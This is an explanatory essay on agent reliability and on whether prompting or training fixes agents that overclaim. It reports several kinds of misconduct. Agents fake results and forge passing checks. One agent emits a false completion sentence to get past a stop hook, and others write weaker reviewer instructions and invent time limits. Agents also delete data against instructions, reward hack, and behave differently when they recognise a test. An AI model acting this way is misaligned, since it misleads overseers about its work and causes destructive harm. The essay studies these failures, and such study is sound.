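# Can prompts and sub-agents make AI agents reliable, or must training change?

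## Agents, scaffolds and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to repair software, operate computers, serve customers and analyse scientific data. On long tasks, agents often skip parts of the work, break instructions, repeat mistakes or overclaim, meaning they report work as more complete or successful than it is. Developers usually respond with a better prompt, a second agent that checks the work, or more software around the model. Some researchers argue that the model learned part of this behaviour in training and that only training can remove it. Whether they are right depends on what an agent consists of, what reliability means, and what would count as fixing the problem.

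### One task through the loop

Suppose a shop's website rejects every order placed on 29 February, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold, which some developers call the harness, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the loop, tools, memory, prompts, checks and any other agents. Before the model receives the programmer's request, the scaffold adds a prompt that might list the available tools, require the model to run the tests before finishing, and forbid any change to the payment records.

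The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a search for the function that reads dates. The scaffold runs the command and appends the output to the text that the model reads next. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe runs in this form, as a series of steps that each contain a thought, an action and an observation. Their 2,518 runs averaged 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work in a computer terminal, and some reached 200.

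All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. When long test logs fill the window, the scaffold must shorten or drop older material, and the rule about the payment records may be lost. If that happens, the model works without the rule from then on, even if it would have followed it reliably.

After the model changes the function, the scaffold may start a reviewer, a separate model run that reads and judges the change. A reviewer is one kind of sub-agent, a separate run that does part of the work for an agent or scaffold. A larger job, such as moving the whole shop to a new date library, might also use an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

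Finally, the model reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. Nothing in the loop guarantees that this is true. The scaffold can rerun the tests and compare the results with the model's report, but only if tests exist and someone has built that check. The results of some tasks, such as a literature survey or an open-ended data analysis, are hard to verify with either a program or a quick human review.

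*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats the agent as a closed loop because the loop can fail even when each individual output looks plausible. For example, the agent can pick the wrong tool, trust an outdated note in its memory, skip a validation step or retry endlessly.

### What sits in the weights and what does not

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Much of a modern agent's training is reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a test, another model or a person) scores the model's attempts and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and so do the model's skills, stored knowledge and habits. A training-level change alters the weights, for instance through new tasks or rewards.

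An inference-time measure can change the text the model reads, the number of times the model runs, or what other software does with the output, but not the model's weights. Such changes can have a large effect. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published computational results. Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents, reported that Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 did far better on this test after the HAL team replaced its own scaffold with one that uses Anthropic's Claude Code. The team then declared the benchmark solved. Some of the improvement came from correcting grading errors by hand, but the weights did not change.

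The distinction between inference-time measures and training is less clear when a developer trains a second model to check the first. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, trained a small model to pick the best of an agent's several attempts. This is an inference-time measure for the agent, whose weights don't change, but it still requires training the second model.

### Reliability is not average success

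Most benchmarks report the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) contrast this with the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. They cite an earlier result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of retail customer service tasks in one attempt, but only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of tasks. So it must have solved some tasks almost always and others only now and then, a difference that the 61% average doesn't show.

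In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues follow this tradition, holding that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence for the exact configuration in use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure for an agent, what range of demands it will meet, or what the limits of its operating conditions are. As a working substitute, they propose twelve metrics in four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

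Consistency asks whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats the same task. The main metric concerns outcomes. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is *p*(1−*p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives

1 − 4*p*(1−*p*) = (2*p*−1)²

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores (0.8)², or 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails nine times in ten also scores 0.64, because it fails as consistently as the first agent succeeds, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent usually succeeds. Other metrics under this heading compare runs by the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends.

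Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when something changes around it, such as a tool returning an error, a database renaming its fields, or the user wording the request differently. Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its own work. Here Rabanser and colleagues separate calibration (tasks rated 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time) from discrimination (the agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it got right). An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and rates every task at 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results to check.

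Safety combines how often an agent breaks a stated constraint with how much harm the violations do. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

### What the measurements found

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The team used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the settings allowed it, the team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice, which made consistent results more likely.

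Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer constraints, but their outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. The February 2026 draft, which covered 14 models, had already reached the main conclusion, according to *New Paper*, a post by team members on AI as Normal Technology.

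The result on paraphrased prompts matters most for anyone hoping to fix agents with better wording. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times to sound like real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, and was told to keep the meaning. Most agents coped well with broken tools and renamed fields, but they varied much more in how they handled the rewordings. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of an open question can lead an agent to run a different search. Some of the loss may come from rewordings that made the task less clear. Even so, an agent's success with one phrasing of a prompt is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

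Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, has since published the final figures, which in a copy from late November 2026 ran from 0.76 to 0.96 for prompt robustness and from 0.55 to 0.87 for outcome consistency. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranked third for reliability. The least accurate, at 16.7%, scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents, mostly because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. The newest models were clearly more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. Scores also depend heavily on the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

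The team's first consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so the team replaced it with (2*p*−1)². The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file that contained them and from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and it blocked access to both.

Five runs give a noisy estimate of *p*, and the noise raises the score. If every task were a coin flip for an agent, its score would average about 0.2, while the formula gives 0 for the true *p*. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another scaffold could produce a different profile. Better models were not much more reliable under a fixed scaffold, but the study leaves open how much a better scaffold would have helped.

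### How errors compound

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and a single error ruins the task, the chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a level *s*. With step accuracy *p*, that length is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For *s* = 50%, it is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which is hard to see on a short test, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

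The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the agent never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues use it for intuition only, and their own experiment contradicts the first assumption. They gave models a table of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but the accuracy of even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The team then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and the more errors a model saw there, the more new ones it made. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect, and GPT-5 with such reasoning could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

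Errors cluster in real work too. Rahman and colleagues had people label the steps of agents' runs as right or wrong. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Recovery shows the opposite pattern, with agents still solving the task after a first mistake in 72% of the software runs but only 19% of the computer-use runs. Software agents were no better at noticing their errors. They missed them in their reasoning in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages exposed them. Computer-use agents usually saw that something was wrong but could not make a fix and verify it.

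A rough calculation shows how much recovery matters. At a 3.0% chance of a first mistake per step, about 43% of 28-step software runs would contain no mistake. If 72% of the rest recover, total success comes to about 84%. The same calculation for computer use, over 33 steps, gives 17% without a mistake and 32% total success. These totals are illustrations rather than estimates, because they leave out runs that decay with no single decisive error, which made up about 43% of the failures in the study. Still, they show that the error rate per step is a poor guide to success unless we also know how often the agent recovers. Rahman and colleagues saw the same pattern of failure under four different harnesses and conclude that the task and its feedback matter more than the scaffold, but the harnesses ran on different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

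Longer tasks lower agents' scores more in some fields than in others. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. As tasks grew longer, a score that gives credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

How an agent's risk of failure changes during a task is still unsettled. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each further minute of work. He gave up that proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, persuaded him that the chance falls as the task proceeds.

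This need not conflict with the clustering of errors. An agent that has worked for an hour without failing probably has a task it can do, so the average risk of failure is lower among the runs that remain, even if no single run becomes safer. Two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty on the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time. The 50% figures that dominate public discussion are therefore little help to a business that needs 99%.

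### Three causes of failure

An agent may fail because it lacks information, lacks an ability, or has a tendency from training to do something else. The same visible failure can have any of these causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Missing information is the easiest cause of failure to test for. Rahman and colleagues found that agents often assume, early in a run, that a tool or software version is present when it is not. If adding the correct information to the prompt fixes the failure, the agent lacked that information.

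More information does not help when a model lacks an ability. The running totals are a clear example, since the models had every number and instruction and still lost count. Such failures tend to become less common with a larger model, more reasoning before each answer, or a tool that does the addition.

A learned tendency is harder to identify. The agent has the information and could do the work or admit that it hasn't, but it does something else because training made that more likely. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic check would expose the fake. One proposed cause is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training in a way the task's author did not intend. The behaviour alone does not prove that reward hacking caused it, since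 an agent may fabricate a result because it cannot compute the real one. But inability would not explain why the agent reported a fake result instead of saying it had none.

The cause of a real incident is often unclear. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The agent may have lacked the information that no other copy existed, or it may have had a habit of deleting without checking. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which the AI assistant of the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. Leaving a database alone takes no special skill, so lack of ability seems an unlikely cause. Either the instruction had dropped out of the context or lost its influence there, or the model tended to act against it.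 Telling these apart would require knowing what text was in the context at that moment, and whether the model does the same thing again when the instruction is clearly visible there.

### Reducing a failure and removing it

The residual rate is how often a failure still occurs after a remedy is in place. Cutting failures from 10% of requests to 1% is a large improvement, and may be enough if a person reads every result before it takes effect. But at 1%, an unsupervised agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would still fail about ten times a day. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

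Testing cannot easily show that a failure has been eliminated. If an agent's true failure rate is *r*, the chance that it completes 300 runs without a failure is (1−*r*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *r* is about 1%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three generalizes this. After *n* runs with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. The shortcut overestimates this limit for very small samples, but even by the exact calculation, five clean runs on a task are compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

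Even these bounds hold only if the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will later do, and they apply only to the agent as tested. Pan and colleagues say that any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow requires retesting the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply. A team that rewrites its prompt every week to stop failures may never collect enough runs on any one version to know whether it has succeeded.

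### Three answers

Rabanser and colleagues list it as an open question whether prompting or further training can make agents more reliable, or whether that requires fundamental changes to the model.

One approach is to change the prompts and the scaffold. Its supporters can point out that many failures come from missing facts and feedback, and that agents recover well where the environment shows them their errors. They would give the model clearer instructions, add reviewers, divide long tasks among sub-agents, or run several attempts and take a vote.

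Another approach is to change the training. On this view, the model's weights hold abilities and tendencies that instructions can't reliably override, so prompts and reviewers make a failure less frequent but don't remove its cause. The remedy would be to change the training tasks and use graders that stop rewarding work that only looks finished.

The last is to enforce limits in ordinary software, whatever the model tends to do. Pan and colleagues advise developers to specify an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as they would an untrusted service account's, with permissions and approval gates that the agent cannot waive. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it through that account, however it interprets its prompt. But these permissions do not stop an agent from skipping half of an analysis and reporting all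 of it as done.

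## The argument that only training removes these failures

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that models learn in training to leave work unfinished and overstate what they have done. He draws mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He calls them misaligned because they oversell their work, play down problems, stop early and sometimes cheat. He doesn't think they pursue hidden goals or sabotage anything on purpose.

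His post is long and informal, but its case against relying on prompts and reviewers comes down to four premises:

1. On hard-to-check tasks, the graders that developers use in training reward work that looks finished.
2. Models therefore learn a general tendency to appear successful, and they carry it into real use.
3. Prompts and reviewers work against this tendency without removing it.
4. A check loses some of its value when a system optimises against it.

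Greenblatt concludes that inference-time measures help, perhaps a lot, but don't remove all the failures. The claim that only training can remove the rest is slightly stronger than his view. He expects that developers will eventually have to build tests of very hard-to-check work and optimise models to do well on them. But he is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the rewards in their current training tasks.

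### What a weak grader teaches

Training can favour one way of working over another only if the grader scores them differently. If a grader can't tell a thorough literature survey from one that only looks thorough, both earn the same score, and the superficial one takes less work. Greenblatt cites a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, written before today's agents existed, in which AIs that learn from human feedback come to pursue measured quality instead of actual quality.

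He gives no numbers, but an example shows how good a grader has to be. Suppose that a model can either attempt a task honestly or fake the result. Honest effort succeeds 40% of the time, and earns 1 point for a success and 0 for an admitted failure. Polished but incomplete work also earns 1 point unless the grader catches it, which happens with probability *d*. Honest effort then earns 0.4 on average and faking earns 1 − *d*, so training favours honest effort only if

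1 − *d* < 0.4, or *d* > 0.6

A grader that catches half of the fakes is not good enough here, because faking still earns 0.5 on average. The harder the task, the more fakes the grader must catch. Catching one in ten is more than enough if the model succeeds 95% of the time, but the grader must catch more than nine in ten if the model succeeds only 10% of the time. This fits Greenblatt's report that the problem is worst on tasks that are both hard to do and hard to check.

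A model can also make an honest attempt and fake the result only if the attempt fails. Its average score is then 0.4 + 0.6(1 − *d*), which exceeds 0.4 whenever the grader misses any fakes. Even with *d* at 0.9, the average is 0.46. To remove the advantage, the grader has to score a caught fake below an honest admission of failure, which is one way of rewarding honest reporting. If a caught fake scores −1 and an honest admission scores 0, faking after a failure averages 1 − 2*d*, which is worse than admitting the failure once the grader catches more than half of the fakes.

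The example leaves out that training reinforces only behaviour a model sometimes shows. This helps the developer, because training never rewards faking if the model never fakes a result.

The evidence that AI companies' graders reward finished-looking work is indirect, because outsiders can't inspect those graders. Greenblatt infers it from what the models leave out. Opus 4.5 tended to skip the parts of a task that were tricky and that a program could not easily check. Agents also wrote narrow tests that were likely to pass instead of testing the whole system end to end. One commenter on the post had seen training reward false claims on a small scale, in a word game where models had to link pairs of words that occur together in common phrases. The models learned to win points by assuring the grader that their phrases were common even when they were not. Training can therefore produce the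 behaviour, but the example doesn't show how much of it in commercial models comes from training.

Stopping early may have a different cause. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before its context window filled up. He suspects that training penalised long runs, or that the scaffolds in training cut off any run that outgrew the window. If so, the habit comes from training, but a grader better at spotting unfinished work might not be enough to remove it.

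Some work that is hard to grade today is easier to grade later. Another commenter pointed out that the predictions in a strategy memo come true or fail within months, and that developers could train on those outcomes. Other work, such as a research agenda, may remain in dispute for years.

### Five attempts to make an agent finish

Greenblatt first noticed the problem with fairly ordinary requests. He gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published result, and told it to work autonomously and thoroughly. The model often skipped substantial parts of the work and didn't mention this in its report.

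Another time, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. Opus 4.5 wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, it called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the conversion, it said it had not.

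He then tried a series of remedies. The simplest was to give the model written instructions to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but the model often did not follow them.

An exit checklist, which made the agent check before finishing whether it had followed its instructions, helped somewhat. But the agent would work through part of the list, fix some of the problems and skip the rest of the steps. Greenblatt had to tell it repeatedly and rather forcefully to go back to the top of the list each time. The agent also tended to record problems as "future work" instead of fixing them. Insistent wording made this less common but didn't end it.

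Greenblatt next used a stop hook, which is software that intervenes when an agent tries to finish. The hook let the agent exit only after it had output a set sentence declaring that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. The agent did not follow the checklist well without the hook, but even with it, the agent sometimes output the sentence when it was plainly false. The hook could check only for the sentence and not the work itself, so the agent could exit without finishing.

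Requiring the agent to launch a reviewer sub-agent helped further, but when the reviewer reported that something was missing, the agent would reply with excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. The agent also cited its real budget as a reason to stop, so Greenblatt ended up suggesting higher budgets than he would otherwise want. Agents that wrote the reviewer's instructions sometimes asked for a much less critical review. Some reviewers believed polished write-ups of work the agent had not done, occasionally even after Greenblatt had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating.

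Finally, he added a planning agent, or orchestrator, to manage the whole process. It split the work into smaller tasks, reviewed what each agent had done, and added a new task for anything missing. This helped because the work no longer stopped when an agent made an excuse, and the orchestrator could give the missing part to a new agent with an empty context window. Sometimes it also helped to have several agents attempt a task in parallel and a reviewer choose the best result.

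Greenblatt says the final setup "mostly" mitigated the problem. Going by impression rather than counts, he estimates that where the failures were strongest, measures he had tailored to them resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of a related one. He also thinks a general-purpose setup, without his judgement about what to patch, would have done worse.

The remedies slowed the work and added various kinds of bloat. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on its steps. Without such a checklist, the model skipped parts of the task for no good reason. Greenblatt found no prompt that reliably produced behavior in between, and settled for a shorter checklist with separate checks in the orchestrator.

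Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks, but Greenblatt saw it cheat far more, and well over half the time on some kinds of task. For example, a model building a software exploit might simulate parts of the attack, which is a normal intermediate step, and then present the mostly simulated result as a full success. The comparison between the two models is weak because Greenblatt moved to harder tasks with no clean automatic grading at about the time Opus 4.6 came out.

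### When agents work towards passing a check

The premise that a check loses value under pressure is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Greenblatt's evidence is again an impression. Reviewers seemed to judge a project's quality less well if the orchestrator had used its own reviews during the project to decide what to work on. He thinks the work had adapted to the orchestrator's reviews, and that this helped it pass somewhat different reviews too. He also saw more cheating when he used more computing power on a task, for instance by choosing the best of several attempts.

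Choosing the best of several attempts can make a user more likely to end up with a cheat. Suppose that one attempt in ten cheats, and that a successful cheat looks better than any honest attempt. A user who runs the agent once gets a cheat 10% of the time. If the user runs it five times and a reviewer picks the best-looking result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the reviewer recognises and discards half of the cheats, the chance is still about 23%. The reviewer has to catch roughly 80% of them before picking from five is as safe as running the agent once. The review can still be worthwhile, because it may also pick better honest work, but it doesn't automatically make the result more trustworthy.

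The same reasoning applies to training, probably with more force, because a developer's grader may score an enormous number of attempts and training reinforces whatever passes. A reviewer that is too easy to fool when it checks an agent's work is also too easy to fool as a grader. So the argument supports better checks in both review and training more directly than it supports training over prompts. Training does have the advantage of making a lasting change. If it works, the agent tends to do the task properly, and the user no longer depends on a reviewer to catch every failure.

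### A habit or a lack of ability

Most of this evidence comes from one expert, Greenblatt, who acknowledges that his use of the models is unusual. He often gives agents very hard tasks outside ordinary software work and leaves them to run unsupervised for a long time. A commenter who works at an AI lab agreed that this brings out the behaviour more reliably than most uses do.

Still, other people have described similar failures. One commenter wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke a test and then called it a pre-existing failure, almost always without checking. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, found that Claude had faked an uncertainty band on a graph by leaving out variations it considered too large and then smoothing the curve. A commenter from AI Village, a project that observes groups of agents, reported that agents had cheated in a hacking challenge by marking its tasks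 as completed. Rahman and colleagues also found fabricated results in their labelled runs, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks.

These examples don't prove that the models could have done better, and Greenblatt concedes that many of them may reflect a lack of ability. An agent that relaxes a constraint without saying so may not recognize that this makes the result worthless, and one that avoids end-to-end tests may be bad at designing them. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, but he attributes most of that gain to its larger context window rather than to better habits.

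He suspects that the failures reflect more than inability, mainly because the AI often reported them when asked. When he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model usually said at once that it had not. In another case, he had agents build a set of questions that required several steps of reasoning, and the first version gave away the answer to one of the steps. The AI presented a neat sample without comment when he asked to see some of the data, but immediately named the flaw when he asked whether it noticed any issues.

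These exchanges show that the model could find the problem when asked, but not that it had already found it when it wrote its report. The question may have prompted a new check. It may also have biased the answer, since Greenblatt noticed that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there was one. In one case, the model kept asking where the issue was when there was none. A fairer test would be to ask the same question about finished and unfinished work and compare the answers.

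One of his examples is harder to explain as a missed check. An agent ran a script to set up new computers and reported the task as done, even though the output contained errors showing that the script had failed. Those errors were in the agent's context, and reporting them required no unusual skill.

The evidence therefore better supports a habit of reporting success too readily than a single, general drive to appear successful. Greenblatt's account is closer to this weaker claim than the phrase "general tendency" suggests. He describes a jumble of motivations and rules of thumb that did well in training, most of which work without a deliberate plan.

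### Prompts that use what training taught

Some users got good results from much simpler prompts. One commenter found that Claude misbehaved mostly when it seemed to have given up on the task as impossible. Prompts that described partial progress as valuable, and failing tests as useful information rather than personal failures, were surprisingly effective against this.

If this holds up, it weakens the idea that a prompt always has to counteract the tendency. The prompt may instead keep the model out of situations that trigger it. That could be enough for a user, even though the tendency remains in the weights. But the commenter gave no counts, and Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents handle the same request differently when it is reworded, so a phrasing that works for one user may not work for another.

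The head of a software security company described a more deliberate version. Much of the company's work is making each task resemble those the models trained on, and giving the model the impression that someone will check every aspect of the result. This too relies on training, because it is meant to bring out the careful behaviour that strict graders rewarded. Even with this approach, when the company's agents find no security flaws in a program, they still tend to report something, such as the lack of a login on a service that was never meant to have one.

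### The same behaviour as good news

The commenter from an AI lab accepted most of Greenblatt's observations but drew a more hopeful conclusion. A few years ago, many researchers feared that models as capable as today's might scheme, or strategically subvert their training and oversight. In the commenter's view, current models instead follow learned rules of thumb that lead them to misrepresent their work, and they generally admit it when asked. Such failures are easier to detect and measure than deliberate deception, and mostly make the model less useful.

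Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that the models generally admit mistakes if asked directly. But he had put the chance of scheming at this level of capability at only about 2%, so its absence didn't change his mind much. He also said he had been wrong to expect that companies wouldn't release models that obviously reward hack, because he had thought this would be easy to train away or mitigate. That matters for his argument, since it suggests that training-level fixes are harder than they sound, or that companies are worse at making them than he assumed.

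The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He thinks models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the work people now give them. He counts dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems. He also thinks the lack of significant scheming or collusion allows developers to use models to monitor other models.

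Models usually answer direct questions honestly, and a scaffold can make use of this by asking them. That matters more for choosing between remedies than whether the models are called "aligned". Greenblatt considers this approach but doubts that it is enough, partly because learning that a result is bad doesn't produce a good one.

### Overclaiming in later models

Greenblatt was already sceptical of what developers report about their own models. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with a model's test results, had led him to expect much better behaviour from Opus 4.5 and 4.6 than he got. He suspected that the company had fitted its models to its own measurements. For the same reason, he doubted that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that he had not used, would be a huge improvement. Anthropic called it its best-aligned model to date but acknowledged that it sometimes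 took concerning actions to get round obstacles. On impossible tasks, it reward hacked about 20% of the time even when clearly told not to.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of Greenblatt's post. One commenter tried it and found it less prone to some of the behaviours he had described, particularly doing only part of the work. The commenter also said that a company that makes training tasks for Anthropic had told them, at least a month before the post, about new Anthropic rules meant to prevent some of these behaviours. If that is right, Anthropic was looking for the cause in the training tasks, as Greenblatt's argument would recommend.

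The system card for Opus 4.7 also gave examples of Mythos Preview misbehaving. In one, the model had never started part of its job, and the sub-agent meant to do it sat idle. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and warned that checking would delay progress. The examples came from various versions of the model, so the released one may not have behaved the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly comments on Anthropic's system cards, judged them in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* to be serious alignment failures that would in several cases get a human employee fired.

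The clearest numbers come from an Anthropic test for dishonest summaries of coding work. Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm, reports them from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026. The older Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases, and Fable 5 did so in 4.6%. That is a reduction of about 93%, larger than any prompt or reviewer achieved in Greenblatt's account. But his tasks were different, Sonnet 4.6 was not one of the two models he used, and Fable 5 was also more capable than Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 still gave some dishonest summaries, so training had not removed the failure either.

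Training also had side effects. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found that the model had become more honest, most of all when it worked as an agent, but worse at some other things, including resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. He guessed that Anthropic had dropped some training in these areas because it encouraged dishonesty. If so, developers face trade-offs like those Greenblatt met with his checklists.

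Results on long, open-ended work look less encouraging than those on coding summaries. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an analysis of the June system card, Anthropic described six recurring patterns of failure, drawing on 886 real sessions of internal use. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts and got around safety restrictions. The cases show that the behaviour persisted in a much stronger model, but not how often it occurred.

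In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, complying more often when a prompt told it to assert something false that it judged to be mostly harmless. Progress on overclaiming evidently doesn't guarantee progress on other kinds of honesty.

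The newest of these models, Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, warns that the model sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, more often when it is set to think less. Anthropic recommends a prompt to discourage this. In the typical early stop the guide describes, the model lists what remains, offers to continue, or halts at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This differs from the early stops that troubled Greenblatt, because an agent that stops early and lists the unfinished parts, though inconvenient, has not overclaimed.

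Two other reports on the same model concern harder research. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites the system card's finding that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This rate is high, but it does not by itself measure false reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a biology exercise in which the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and overestimated how new its ideas were. The overestimates could come from a lack of ability, a habit of overselling, or both.

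Another weakness of all the system card figures is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's examination of the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little to no estimate of how much this changes the results. When Anthropic tried suppressing this recognition in Opus 4.7, its measures of deception and important omissions rose slightly more than in previous models, an effect Anthropic called modest. If the effect on Mythos 5.2 is similar, the improvement in overclaiming is real but somewhat smaller than it looks.

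### How the forecasts stand

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He expected the problem to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. He thought commercial pressure would fix the failures that customers notice, but he was less confident about those that are hard to measure.

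With about four months left, the first forecast looks likely to come true for everyday coding. False claims of success have become much rarer in Anthropic's tests, and at least one user noticed an improvement as early as Opus 4.7. The second forecast looks doubtful because Anthropic still sees its newest model stop early and recommends a prompt to discourage it.

Greenblatt was more confident that models would get better at finishing their work than that they would stop overselling it. So far, the published evidence that models oversell less is stronger than the evidence that they finish more of their work. That may only reflect what Anthropic chose to measure, since a model that "sometimes" stops early could still stop early much less often than Opus 4.5 did.

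His forecasts are hard to score because they don't refer to a fixed set of tasks. He meant tasks that are as hard to check as his were, and as difficult for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with agents working as independently relative to their abilities. A model can therefore improve on every existing test and still oversell its work on the harder jobs people now give it. Neither Anthropic's coding summaries nor the scattered user reports test for that.

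## What changing the prompt can and cannot do

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only bring out behaviour that the weights already support. It can still change behaviour a lot, because the same model can work carefully or carelessly depending on the text it reads. In a simple theoretical setting, researchers can say exactly when a good enough prompt exists and when the weights have to change. But in experiments with real agents, adding one sentence to the prompt sometimes removes nearly all of a model's cheating and sometimes hardly any.

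### A prompt as evidence

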